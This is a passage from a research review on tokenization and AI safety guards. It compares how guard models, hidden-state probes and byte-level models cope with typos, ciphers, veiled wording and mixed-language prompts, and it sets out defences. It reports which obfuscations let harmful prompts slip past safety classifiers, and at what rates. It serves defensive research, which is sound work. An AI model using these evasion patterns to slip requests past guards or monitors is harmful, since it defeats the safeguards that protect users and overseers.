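*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) is the broadest test of guard models. Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 of them, including Meta's Llama Guard series, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. They also tested Mistral 7B, a general model, with two different moderation prompts. Each model had to label 100 plainly unsafe English prompts and 100 safe ones. They altered the prompts in four ways: typing errors in the keywords, camouflaged keywords, ciphers, and veiled expressions, which hint at a topic without naming it. The table averages their results within each category.

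| Prompts | Unsafe missed, 4 Granite models | Unsafe missed, 11 others | Safe flagged, 4 Granite models | Safe flagged, 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Typing errors | 1% | 23% | 22% | 1% |
| Camouflaged keywords | 1% | 24% | 42% | 6% |
| Veiled expressions | 6% | 39% | – | – |
| Ciphers | 36% | 82% | 61% | 18% |

Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of all guard downloads in early 2025, did better than most. It missed 1% of the intact unsafe prompts and 8% of those with a mixture of typing errors. Each prompt had five misspelled versions, and Llama Guard missed at least one version of 20% of the prompts.

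Typing errors barely affect Granite Guardian's detection of unsafe prompts, but they can lead it to flag safe ones. When safe prompts contained a mixture of errors, one of its two smallest versions flagged half of them and the other flagged 10%. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that these models have learned to treat camouflaged keywords as unsafe whatever the prompt says. Chat models could learn the same shortcut if their safety training includes fragmented harmful requests but no fragmented harmless ones.

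The cipher results suggest that the guards could not decode the text at all. The eleven other models flagged 18% of the unsafe prompts and 18% of the safe ones, so their labels did not distinguish between the two.

Tokenization explains only part of this pattern. Veiled expressions consist of ordinary words with ordinary tokens, yet they caused more misses than typing errors did, which suggests that the guards depend heavily on explicit vocabulary. Models with the same tokenizer can also differ a lot. A mixture of typing errors raised the miss rate by 20 points for Llama Guard 3 1B but by only 7 points for the 8B version. However, the miss rates of three guards based on Llama 2 all rose by 10 to 12 points from different starting rates (14%, 6% and 0%). Either their shared tokenizer or their shared base model could explain the similar increases. With 100 prompts per condition, differences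 of a few points may be due to chance.

Researchers have shown that changing token boundaries can change a guard model's classification even when all the letters of a word remain.

The unsafe prompts in this test were blatant, and Bassani and Sanchez expect guards to do worse on subtler ones. They did not test commercial moderation services or check whether a chat model would have answered the prompts that got past a guard.

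### Prompts that mix languages

Guards also handle some text badly even when real users aren't trying to disguise anything. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to collect more than 20,000 prompts for image generators. Participants looked for prompts that produced harmful or offensive pictures, and could write in any language or mixture of languages. The researchers then ran the mixed-language prompts through ShieldGemma, once as written and once with the non-English parts translated.

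For 2.13% of the prompts, ShieldGemma flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. These prompts made up 39% of those it flagged in English. For Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, the figures were 5.27% and 25%.

The filters made the opposite mistake nearly as often, at rates of 1.57% for ShieldGemma and 4.97% for Perspective API. One of them flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for "rope", but passed the same request with the English word. So mixing languages made the filters inconsistent more than it made them lenient.

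It is hard to say how much tokenization contributed. A word like "igiya" probably splits into several pieces, but the filter's training data may also have included too little Hausa for it to recognize the word in any form. Google Translate produced the English versions and may have made some of them sound more or less alarming than the originals. Both filters also screened requests for images, where the danger often lies in what the image would show rather than in the words.

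### Cleaning up the text first

One defence is to normalize the text before it reaches the guard. Normalization converts different ways of writing the same character into one, removes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces. It takes almost no compute and can help a great deal. In *TokSuite*, the one tokenizer that converted decorative letters to plain ones had a much smaller drop in accuracy than the average on such text.

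Normalization can also destroy meaning. A standard Unicode conversion turns 2⁵ into 25, and stripping accents turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), which a guard model might flag. Normalization doesn't fix ordinary typos such as "raisns", because they already consist of plain letters.

Spelling correction can repair typos, and Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning the input may reduce some of the problems they found with them, though they did not test this. Zhu and colleagues' automatic corrector did not improve the accuracy of the models that received its output. Names and local words are a particular problem. "Banku ne m3ko", a prompt from the Ghanaian collection, names a dish, and the 3 stands for the letter ɛ. A corrector trained on English would treat all three words as mistakes.

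It is safer to keep the original and give the guard both versions, blocking the message if either looks unsafe. This about doubles the cost of running the guard and can also raise the false alarm rate. If each version triggers a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, depending on how often the false alarms coincide.

If the guard checks only the corrected text, the chat model should receive the same text. Otherwise the guard may approve a question about radishes while the chat model answers one about raisins.

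Moved token boundaries need no such repair in a service that accepts only text, because its own tokenizer restores the canonical sequence.

### Counting characters per token

Instead of repairing fragmented text, a filter can try to detect it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose dividing the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens:

characters per token = characters / tokens

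"The dog eats raisins" has 20 characters, counting spaces. If a tokenizer splits it into 5 tokens, it averages 4.0 characters per token. The same text in an unfamiliar encoding might also have 20 characters but need 16 tokens, an average of 1.25. A filter with a threshold of 2.71, the value Zychlinski and Kainan found best for Llama 3.2's tokenizer, would pass the first version and flag the second. The service has to tokenize the message anyway, so the check adds little computation.

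The test used about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. It covered the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92. Accuracy was at least 99.1% for every combination of tokenizer and encoding. The usual alternative is to measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. That requires running a model, and with three small models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate the plain prompts from the encoded ones.

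These results are impressive for a filter based on a simple division, but most of the test messages were encoded, and very few messages in real traffic are. Suppose one message in 1,000 is encoded, and the filter misclassifies 0.5% of encoded messages and 0.5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 500.

The method targets text that is encoded throughout, not text with a few misspelled words. If only "raisins" splits into four tokens instead of two, the example sentence takes 7 tokens and scores 2.86, still above the threshold. In a message of 200 characters and 50 tokens, two extra tokens would lower the score only from 4.0 to 3.85, even if the split word is the one that makes the request dangerous.

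Zychlinski and Kainan propose a sliding window for messages that are only partly encoded. It calculates the score separately for each short run of tokens, five in their example. A short window is more sensitive, but it will also react to brief passages of harmless text that happen to split into many small tokens.

The filter's assumption is that normal text has long tokens, and this often fails outside English prose:

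- **Code.** The expression "a[i][j]+=b[j][i]" has 16 characters. If it takes 10 tokens, it scores 1.6. Some tokenizers also give every digit its own token, so a column of figures scores about 1.
- **Names.** "Banku ne m3ko" has 13 characters. A tokenizer that needs six tokens for it would give it a score of 2.2, which is below all four thresholds.
- **Other languages.** A Chinese character often represents a whole syllable or word, so even a perfectly tokenized sentence has few characters per token. For Odia, which Qwen3's tokenizer splits about ten times as finely as English, a score of 4 would fall to roughly 0.4.

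The first two are calculations from assumed token counts, but Zychlinski and Kainan themselves found that the method worked much less well on Chinese and Arabic. To address this, they use a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which was trained almost entirely on English. It usually splits a Chinese character into several tokens, none of which is a readable character. Decoding each token separately therefore gives more characters than the original text had. The Chinese for "how are you?" has three characters and takes six GPT-2 tokens, so the ratio of decoded to original characters is at least 2, while for English it is 1.

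This identifies the script, so the filter can treat such messages differently. It does not obviously help with Hausa or with Hindi typed in Latin letters, which may split into many short tokens and still have a ratio near 1. The researchers also did not test encoded text in non-Latin scripts.

Even a correct flag only means the text is unusual. A service that blocked every flagged message would repeat Granite Guardian's mistake on a larger scale. The score is more useful for choosing which messages to send to a slower, better classifier.

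### The changed tokenizer in Prompt Guard 2

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has a modified tokenizer designed to resist fragmented tokens and inserted spaces, according to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*. Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower job than Llama Guard. It looks for text that tries to override a model's instructions, regardless of whether the topic is harmful. Its two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters, which makes them much smaller than a chat model. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall, the security framework that includes Prompt Guard 2, in production.

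With false alarms held at 1%, the new version's larger model caught 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's English test, up from 21.2% for the old version. Meta attributes the improvement to a new loss function, which penalises overconfidence on harmless training examples. Meta reports no comparison of the same model with the old and new tokenizers, so the effect of the new tokenizer is unknown.

Fragmentation also reduces how much text Prompt Guard 2 can scan at once. The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. A 2,000-character message fits into one segment at 4.0 characters per token, but at 1.25 characters per token it takes 1,600 tokens and needs four segments. A segment boundary may then split a sentence that is suspicious only as a whole.

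Some toxicity classifiers avoid subword tokens altogether by working on characters.

### Classifiers that use the chat model's hidden states

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google both reported on production classifiers that are probes on the chat model's hidden states. The chat model computes these states anyway, so the classifiers do not need to process the text again. They therefore depend on the chat model's tokenizer and on the information about the text's meaning in those states.

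Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system, which looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe uses activations from all layers of Claude and scores the conversation continuously, including the answer as Claude writes it. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange too. The final score is

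score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × separate classifier

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports extra computation of about 1%. In 2025, Anthropic had found that a classifier that reused the model's internal states and added only one layer's worth of computation could slightly outperform a separate classifier that required about 25% extra computation.

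Google's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes now used in Google's public Gemini services. The probe classifies the clear cases, and a language model handles the uncertain ones, about 8%. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

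The same work shows that probes can fail on unfamiliar input. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long ones. The team's chosen design, also trained without long prompts, missed 3%. Fragmentation changes the input in a different way, and neither company reports a test on misspelled requests. Experiments by David and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because probes that averaged over 16 tokens lost little accuracy when a message had a few typing errors. Anthropic's probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, and it uses a running average when deployed.

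A probe on the chat model can detect only what that model represents internally. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on harmful text in encodings that Llama 3.1 8B could not read. The AUROC was about 0.6, close to chance. After they fine-tuned the model to read the encodings, the same probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.989 without retraining, compared with 0.999 on plain text. In this model, at least, the probe could detect harmfulness in encoded text once the model had learned to read it.

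The probe's failures are therefore less worrying than a separate guard's. If the probe misses a harmful request because the model did not interpret it correctly, the model is also unlikely to give a useful answer. But a separate guard can miss a request that the model interprets correctly.

### A shared tokenizer and shared failures

A developer can also remove the tokenizer mismatch without using hidden states. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 has the same tokenizer as the Llama 4 chat models it is meant to protect, so both models receive a misspelled word as the same tokens. But the guard is still a different network with its own training, and the gap between the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 shows how much such differences can matter.

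Sharing a tokenizer could also make the chat model and the guard fail on the same requests. Suppose that, out of 1,000 fragmented harmful requests, the chat model would answer 100 and the guard would miss 100. If the failures are independent, about 10 requests get past both, but if both fail on the same 100, the guard stops none of the requests the chat model would answer. A guard with a different tokenizer might miss more requests overall and still stop more of these.

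The best evidence on this point comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared a probe that reads the chat model's hidden states with two separate classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get past the safeguards. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers, and took less compute. These results support using systems that process a request in different ways, but they don't show whether the probe misses the same harmful requests that the chat model fails to refuse. That overlap is more worrying because the probe and the refusals depend on the same hidden states. If fragmentation weakened the harmfulness signal in a request that the model still understood, both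 could fail together. In Anthropic's system, the separate classifier would not help either, because it examines only the exchanges that the probe sends to it.

Researchers could directly measure how often a guard model and a chat model miss the same fragmented requests. They would train the same guard twice, once with the chat model's tokenizer and once with another, and count the fragmented requests that get past both the guard and the chat model each time.

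## Models that read bytes, and what they would change for safety

A chat model and its guard model can split the same misspelled word into different pieces because each depends on a fixed vocabulary. Byte-level models have no such vocabulary and process text as stored bytes, so most typing errors change only a byte or two of a word. Researchers have tested these models almost entirely on harmless tasks, so any benefit for refusals is still an inference.

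### Plain bytes

The simplest design gives the network every byte as a separate input. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) did this with a modified version of mT5, a multilingual Google model that uses subword tokens. The word "raisins" becomes the numbers 114, 97, 105, 115, 105, 110, 115. The misspelling "raisns" becomes 114, 97, 105, 115, 110, 115, the same sequence without the second 105.

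Each byte value picks out one row of an embedding table, as a token does, but the table has only 256 rows plus a few for control symbols. A row for the letter r can't hold much information about meaning, so the layers have to build every word from its letters. The vocabulary takes up 66% of the parameters in the 582-million-parameter mT5 but only 0.1% in the ByT5 of the same size, which leaves the rest for the layers.

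ByT5 worked best when its encoder, which reads the input, was three times as deep as its decoder, which writes the answer. Xue and colleagues suspect that the encoder needs the extra layers to learn a "soft lexicon", a mapping from a huge number of word forms to their meanings. This resembles the inner lexicon proposed for token-based models, but ByT5 needs it for every word, not only those the tokenizer splits.

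Reading bytes makes sequences longer. An mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average, so ByT5 takes about four times as many steps to process the same text. Pretraining ByT5 took a third longer than pretraining mT5, even though ByT5 was trained on only a quarter as much text. On XNLI, where the input is two sentences and the output is a single digit, ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5.

### Grouping bytes where the next one is hard to predict

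Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, avoided most of this cost by grouping bytes into patches and running the large network once per patch. Their model, BLT, works in five steps:

1. A small byte-level language model predicts each byte from the bytes before it.
2. A new patch starts wherever that prediction is very uncertain.
3. A light encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector.
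4. A large transformer, which does most of the computation, processes these vectors.
5. A light decoder turns the results back into bytes.

BLT measures uncertainty as entropy:

H(i) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

p(v) is the probability that the small model gives to byte v at position i, and the sum runs over all possible bytes. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next byte and 2 bits if four bytes are equally likely. In "George R.R. Martin", the entropy is high at "G" and again at "e", then stays low, so everything after the "G" forms a single patch.

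A misspelling can redraw these boundaries. The table gives invented entropies for "raisins" and "raisns", with a new patch wherever the entropy exceeds 1.5.

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raisins | r 3.1 | a 1.4 | i 1.0 | s 0.7 | i 0.5 | n 0.1 | s 0.1 | raisins |
| raisns | r 3.1 | a 1.4 | i 1.0 | s 0.7 | n 0.5 | s 2.2 | | raisn, s |

The entropy at the fifth position is the same in both rows because the small model has read "rais" both times and makes the same prediction. After it reads "raisn", its next prediction is uncertain, so a boundary appears before the last letter. The large transformer then gets two vectors instead of one, much as it would if BPE had split the word.

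BLT's encoder, however, computes a patch's vector from its letters, so similar spellings can get similar vectors even when the patch boundaries move. Token embeddings are looked up in a list, where the entry for "raisn", if there is one, has no built-in connection with the entry for "raisin".

BLT still uses lookup tables. For each byte, it looks up stored vectors for the groups of three to eight bytes that end there and adds them to the byte's embedding. The three-letter groups in "raisins" are rai, ais, isi, sin and ins, while "raisns" has rai, ais, isn and sns, so the misspelling shares only two of the original five. Pagnoni and colleagues found these tables vital for matching the performance of token-based models. BLT therefore still depends partly on familiar spellings.

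### Learned grouping

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, removed the separate small model. In their design, H-Net, the network learns where to put boundaries while it learns everything else. An encoder first computes a state for every byte. H-Net then compares each state with the one before it:

p(t) = ½ × (1 − cos(q(t), k(t−1)))

The vectors q(t) and k(t−1) are learned transformations of the states at byte t and at the byte before it, and cos is their cosine similarity. A new chunk starts when p(t) is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine is zero or negative. For example, a cosine of 0.6 gives a p(t) of 0.2, so the chunk continues, while a cosine of −0.4 gives a p(t) of 0.7 and starts a new chunk.

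H-Net passes only the states at the chunk starts to its main network, then spreads the results back over the bytes. A yes-or-no boundary is hard to train because a slight change in the weights usually doesn't move it. Where confidence in a boundary is low, H-Net blends the vectors of neighbouring chunks so that training can adjust the boundary gradually. An extra term in the loss keeps the average chunk length near a chosen value. The main network can be another H-Net, which groups the chunks again.

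On ordinary English, the version of H-Net with one stage of grouping learned to start chunks mostly at spaces. When the researchers deleted some of the spaces, it often still found the boundaries between words. That is an advantage over a tokenizer, which in the Turkish example from *TokSuite* produced meaningless fragments when a space was missing. A wrong letter inside a word could still create a new boundary in H-Net, because it changes the states being compared. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

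### Converting a token-based model

Few developers would train a flagship model from scratch just to change its input, so several teams have converted existing models. They keep the large network and replace the tokenizer, the embeddings and the output layer with small byte-level modules. Hwang and colleagues converted Llama 3.2 3B this way, and its average over seven benchmarks fell from 64.7% to 61.7%. Converting Llama 3.1 8B to a BLT lowered its MMLU score from 66.3% to 63.7%, and its score on the easier ARC questions fell much further, from 83.4% to 66.6%.

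The best result comes from *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which converted Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model with less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. In the first stage of training, the large network stays frozen while the new modules learn to imitate the tokenizer and the embeddings. In the second, the whole model trains on bytes. Bolmo 7B scored 65.5% on science questions (Olmo 3 scored 66.3%), 48.9% in mathematics (55.3%) and 40.7% in programming (39.5%). Some training data made for spelling and letter manipulation helped it score 75.1% on tests of those skills, where Olmo 3 scored 56.0%. It outperformed earlier public byte-level models of its size in every category but one, where it trailed slightly.

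A converted model may inherit some of the fragmentation it was supposed to remove. Bolmo learns to put its boundaries where the old tokenizer did, and matches them with over 99% accuracy. It also adds to each byte the old embedding of the longest token that ends there. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, the w of "lower" would get the embedding of "low". In "lpwer", the longest token ending at the w is "w" itself, so the w would get a different embedding, and the boundaries would probably follow the tokenizer's l, p, w, er as well. The second stage of training lets the model make better use of the letters, but Minixhofer and colleagues measured only its knowledge of spelling and did not test how well it handles misspelled words.

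Research in 2026 has mostly dealt with computation and with better ways to group bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) studies transformers that keep a separate position for every byte throughout. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the boundaries between groups. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that the extra computation bytes require matters less as models grow, if the models write from left to right. The disadvantage persisted in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out positions.

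No major assistant is known to read raw bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all the leading language models still relied on subword tokens. Users have since reported glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which suggests that this hasn't changed, because only a model with a fixed vocabulary can have them.

### Writing bytes without reading them

Software can also make an ordinary token-based model produce its answer one byte at a time, without changing the model. This technique has a similar name and takes fewer resources, but it does much less than switching to a model that reads bytes.

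In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed their version to handle prompts that stop in the middle of a word. For example, the tokenizer splits the prompt "Hello wor" into "Hello" and " wor", and OLMo 2 then gives the obvious continuation, "ld", a probability of only about 0.0005. If the prompt stops at "Hello", the same model gives " world" a probability of 0.03. The continuation "ld" is so unlikely because " world" was always a single token in training, so "ld" never came after " wor".

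The program ByteSampler lists the normal token sequences that begin with the letters of the prompt. For the prompt "Hello wor", these include "Hello" followed by " world" or by " worst". ByteSampler runs the model on the sequences, groups them by the first letter after the prompt, and adds up the probabilities in each group. The sum for "l" is the probability that the next byte is an l. On average, this requires less than one extra token of computation.

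This applies only to the last few bytes of the prompt. Hayase and colleagues prove that beyond a fixed distance from the end, every sequence on the list has the tokens the tokenizer normally produces. If a user asks "Can my dog eat raisns with yoghurt?", the model still receives the usual fragments of "raisns". In a chat, the markers that close the user's turn come after the message, so even a misspelled last word is not at the end of the prompt.

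The model therefore computes the same hidden states from the misspelled word as before, and any harmfulness signal in them is unchanged. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) makes the general point that the choice of output alphabet does not alter the model's statistical properties. When Altıntaş and colleagues applied byte-level probabilities to their misspelled questions, the scores improved only a little.

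### How much of the robustness comes from bytes

Byte-level models usually handle damaged text better than token-based models, but the comparisons often don't separate the effect of reading bytes from the effects of training data, model size and how the bytes are grouped.

The tests of ByT5 are now mainly of historical interest. They compared it with mT5 models of the same size, and neither model was trained on damaged text. With a tenth of the characters missing, ByT5 lost 11.4 points on XNLI and mT5 lost 18.3. With random capitals, the losses were 5.9 and 19.2 points. ByT5 was trained on a quarter as much text, so more data cannot explain its advantage, but its wider layers, deeper encoder and greater computation per sentence may have helped.

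When Altıntaş and colleagues gave every model the same layers, the advantage was much smaller, and their byte-level model was only slightly more robust than the average. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte-level model trained on only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. But the differences in robustness remained when the team trained four of the models on the same amount of text, so a lack of text is unlikely to explain the byte-level model's modest result.

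BLT is a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters. Pagnoni and colleagues tested it on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test that asks how a situation continues, after damaging the questions in five ways. On average, BLT scored about 8 points higher than a token-based Llama 3 trained on the same data. With a tenth of the characters missing, it led by 4.4 points (58.2% against 53.8%). The standard Llama 3.1, trained on about 16 times as much data, scored 57.3% with missing characters and came close to BLT on average across the five kinds of damage. At least on this test, training on far more data can help about as much as switching to bytes.

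The comparison by Hwang and colleagues is the most informative because it includes both a plain byte model and a grouping model, alongside a token-based model with 760 million parameters. All the models had the same training text and used the same amount of computation per byte. The table gives their accuracy on HellaSwag, where guessing would score 25%.

| Text | Token-based | Plain bytes | H-Net, two stages |
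|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 54.5% | 40.5% | 57.4% |
| Missing characters | 29.9% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| Repeated characters | 27.8% | 27.2% | 30.4% |
| Random capitals | 27.1% | 29.3% | 39.3% |
| All capitals | 38.9% | 38.5% | 57.1% |
| Spaced-out capitals | 31.1% | 30.4% | 30.8% |

The plain byte model was no more accurate on damaged text than the token-based model, averaging 30.7% against 30.9%. Hwang and colleagues also report a robustness score, the share of its lead over guessing that a model keeps when the text is damaged. The plain byte model scored much higher (36.9 against 20.2), but only because its lead on undamaged text was smaller.

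H-Net improved by about 7 points on average. Nearly nine tenths of the gain came from the two rows with unusual capitals. A model that reads bytes can easily learn that a capital letter and its lowercase form go together, even though they are different bytes. A tokenizer, however, may split "RAISINS" into tokens that have nothing in common with those for "raisins". With missing or repeated characters, which are more like ordinary misspellings, the gain was only 2 to 3 points, and every model scored close to chance. These models are far too small for their results to predict how a current assistant would perform.

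Byte models change both how text is split and how each piece is embedded, but *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) changes only the embedding. It keeps the GPT-2 tokenizer, so a typo splits a word into as many pieces as before, and computes each token's embedding from its bytes. On 110 pairs of prompts with and without a typo, the typo changed the predictions less than it did with ordinary embeddings. Part of the damage from fragmentation therefore occurs because token numbers carry no information about spelling, and a developer could reduce it without giving up the tokenizer. The method does not correct every error. Given "Don't judge a boook by its", the models with byte-based and ordinary embeddings both continued with "size", though both had continued the clean prompt with "cover".

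Larger models also handle typos better, though estimates of the effect differ. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that at a typo rate of 10%, small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their performance and large ones lost 3.7%. Altıntaş and colleagues found that size had little effect. If the Gemma result holds at larger sizes, reading bytes instead of tokens may do little to improve how a flagship model handles ordinary typos.

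Claims that byte-level models now "match" token-based ones should also be read with some care, because they often rest on bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode a byte of text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure gives different scores to models with different tokenizers even when none of them has learned anything. An untrained byte model assigns equal probability to 256 values and needs 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, each covering about 4.6 bytes, needs log₂(50,257) / 4.6, or about 3.4. Across trained models with different tokenizers, bits per byte was also only weakly related to scores on four benchmarks. Task scores are better evidence, and on those the two-stage H-Net leads, averaging 55.5% over seven benchmarks against 53.3% for the token-based model.

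### Text that cannot be decoded

A model that writes bytes can also produce invalid text. Computers usually store text as UTF-8, in which a plain English letter takes one byte and most other characters take two to four. The first byte of a longer character determines how many must follow. The é in "café" is stored as 195 followed by 169. If a model writes 195 and then the byte for a plain letter, the 195 doesn't form a valid character, and a program that tries to display the text will fail or show a placeholder.

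A model has to learn these rules from examples. Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, tracked a model with 355 million parameters as it trained on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but learning to produce valid UTF-8 took 4.2 billion. They then gave the finished model the first two bytes of a character and had it continue, with partial credit for incomplete characters. It scored 96.2% on common characters and 87.0% on characters it had never seen. Without partial credit, the scores were substantially lower.

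The tested model used BPE and fell back on single bytes only for characters outside its vocabulary. Most current chat models do the same, so they can already produce invalid text. A model that writes only bytes has more chances to do so, but Xue and colleagues never saw ByT5 do it. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so the problem probably concerns rare characters.

Moon and colleagues suggest that unusual input might push a model into invalid output that safety filters misread, but they did not test this. Some programs delete invalid bytes and others replace them with a placeholder, so a guard and a user could receive different versions of the same answer. A service can prevent this by decoding the answer once and giving both the same text.

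### The nearest evidence on harm

Toxicity classifiers that read characters come closest to a test of byte-reading models on harmful text. The best known is the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, described a character-level model for the service in 2022. In the mixed-language test by Rastogi and colleagues, Perspective missed a smaller share of the prompts than ShieldGemma, which reads subword tokens, but it still missed a quarter of the prompts that it flagged in English translation.

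The character-based filter did better, but the two filters also differed in their training data and in what they looked for. Translation replaces whole words, and a model cannot work out from the letters of "igiya" that it means "rope". The result is stronger evidence that a large problem remains with character input than that character input solves part of it.

The evaluations in the main papers on ByT5, BLT, H-Net and Bolmo do not measure how often a chat model refuses harmful requests, misspelled or not. They cover knowledge, reasoning, translation, programming and spelling.

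Bolmo at least makes such a test cheap. Minixhofer and colleagues gave it the ability to follow instructions without any further training, by adding the changes that such training had made to Olmo 3:

new Bolmo = Bolmo + (instruction-tuned Olmo 3 − Olmo 3)

The calculation applies to the weights of the large network, which the two models share. It raised Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 31.1% to 67.4%, just above the instruction-tuned Olmo 3's 66.9%. Researchers could add the changes from safety training in the same way. They could then compare how two models with the same safety training but different input respond to clean and misspelled harmful requests. A negative result would be hard to interpret because Bolmo copies the old token boundaries. The test would be worth repeating on a converted model with longer patches, which Minixhofer and colleagues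 also trained.

### From bytes to a refusal

Byte input would fix the segmentation of a text, which is the first step of recognition. Each text has only one byte sequence, so nobody can split the same letters differently for a plain byte model. Glitch tokens would also largely disappear. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, but most of the others are common enough to be well trained.

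However, text that looks the same can consist of different bytes. An é may be one character or an e followed by a separate accent, and decorative letters have different bytes from plain ones. In the tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, decorative text hurt the byte-level model as much as it hurt the average model. A service that uses a byte-level model would still have to normalize its input.

Reading bytes can at best make the second step, comprehension, easier. The model can detect that "raisns" is one letter short of "raisins", but it still has to infer which word the user meant, and the bytes don't contain the missing letter either. Even CANINE, the character-level model tested by Tao and colleagues, lost quality on misspelled text. Some misspellings are also real words, and no input format can show that "dessert" should have been "desert".

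Nobody has measured a harmfulness signal in a byte-level model on misspelled requests. If similar spellings lead to similar hidden states, a signal that the model learned from correctly spelled requests should carry over to misspelled ones more easily than in a model with a tokenizer. A probe would still have some of the same problems. For example, in a model that groups bytes into patches, a typo near the end of a message could change the last patch, and with it the state that the probe reads.

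The last step, refusal, depends on what safety training covers, and changing the input format does not add misspelled requests to the training data. A model that understood more of these requests but refused the same share of those it understood would give more harmful answers. Suppose a token-based model understands 80% of a set of misspelled harmful requests and refuses 70% of those it understands. It answers 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, of the set harmfully. If a byte-level model understands 95% and has the same refusal rate, it answers 28.5% harmfully. To match the token-based model's 24%, it would have to refuse about 75% of the requests it understands.

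This calculation favours building a byte-level guard before a byte-level chat model. A guard that reads misspellings better than the chat model can only improve safety, as long as it doesn't flag more harmless messages, because its understanding never helps anyone carry out a request. Guards also tend to be small, and ByT5 compared best with mT5 at small sizes. With 300 million parameters, ByT5 scored 67.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while mT5 scored 60.2. Above a billion parameters, mT5 was slightly ahead. The main objection is speed, because a guard reads a long message and returns a short label, and ByT5 was slowest on that kind of task. A practical byte-level guard would therefore probably need to group its bytes. Its developers would still have to train it on both harmful and harmless misspelled messages, or it could learn to flag bad spelling, as Granite Guardian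 seems to have done.
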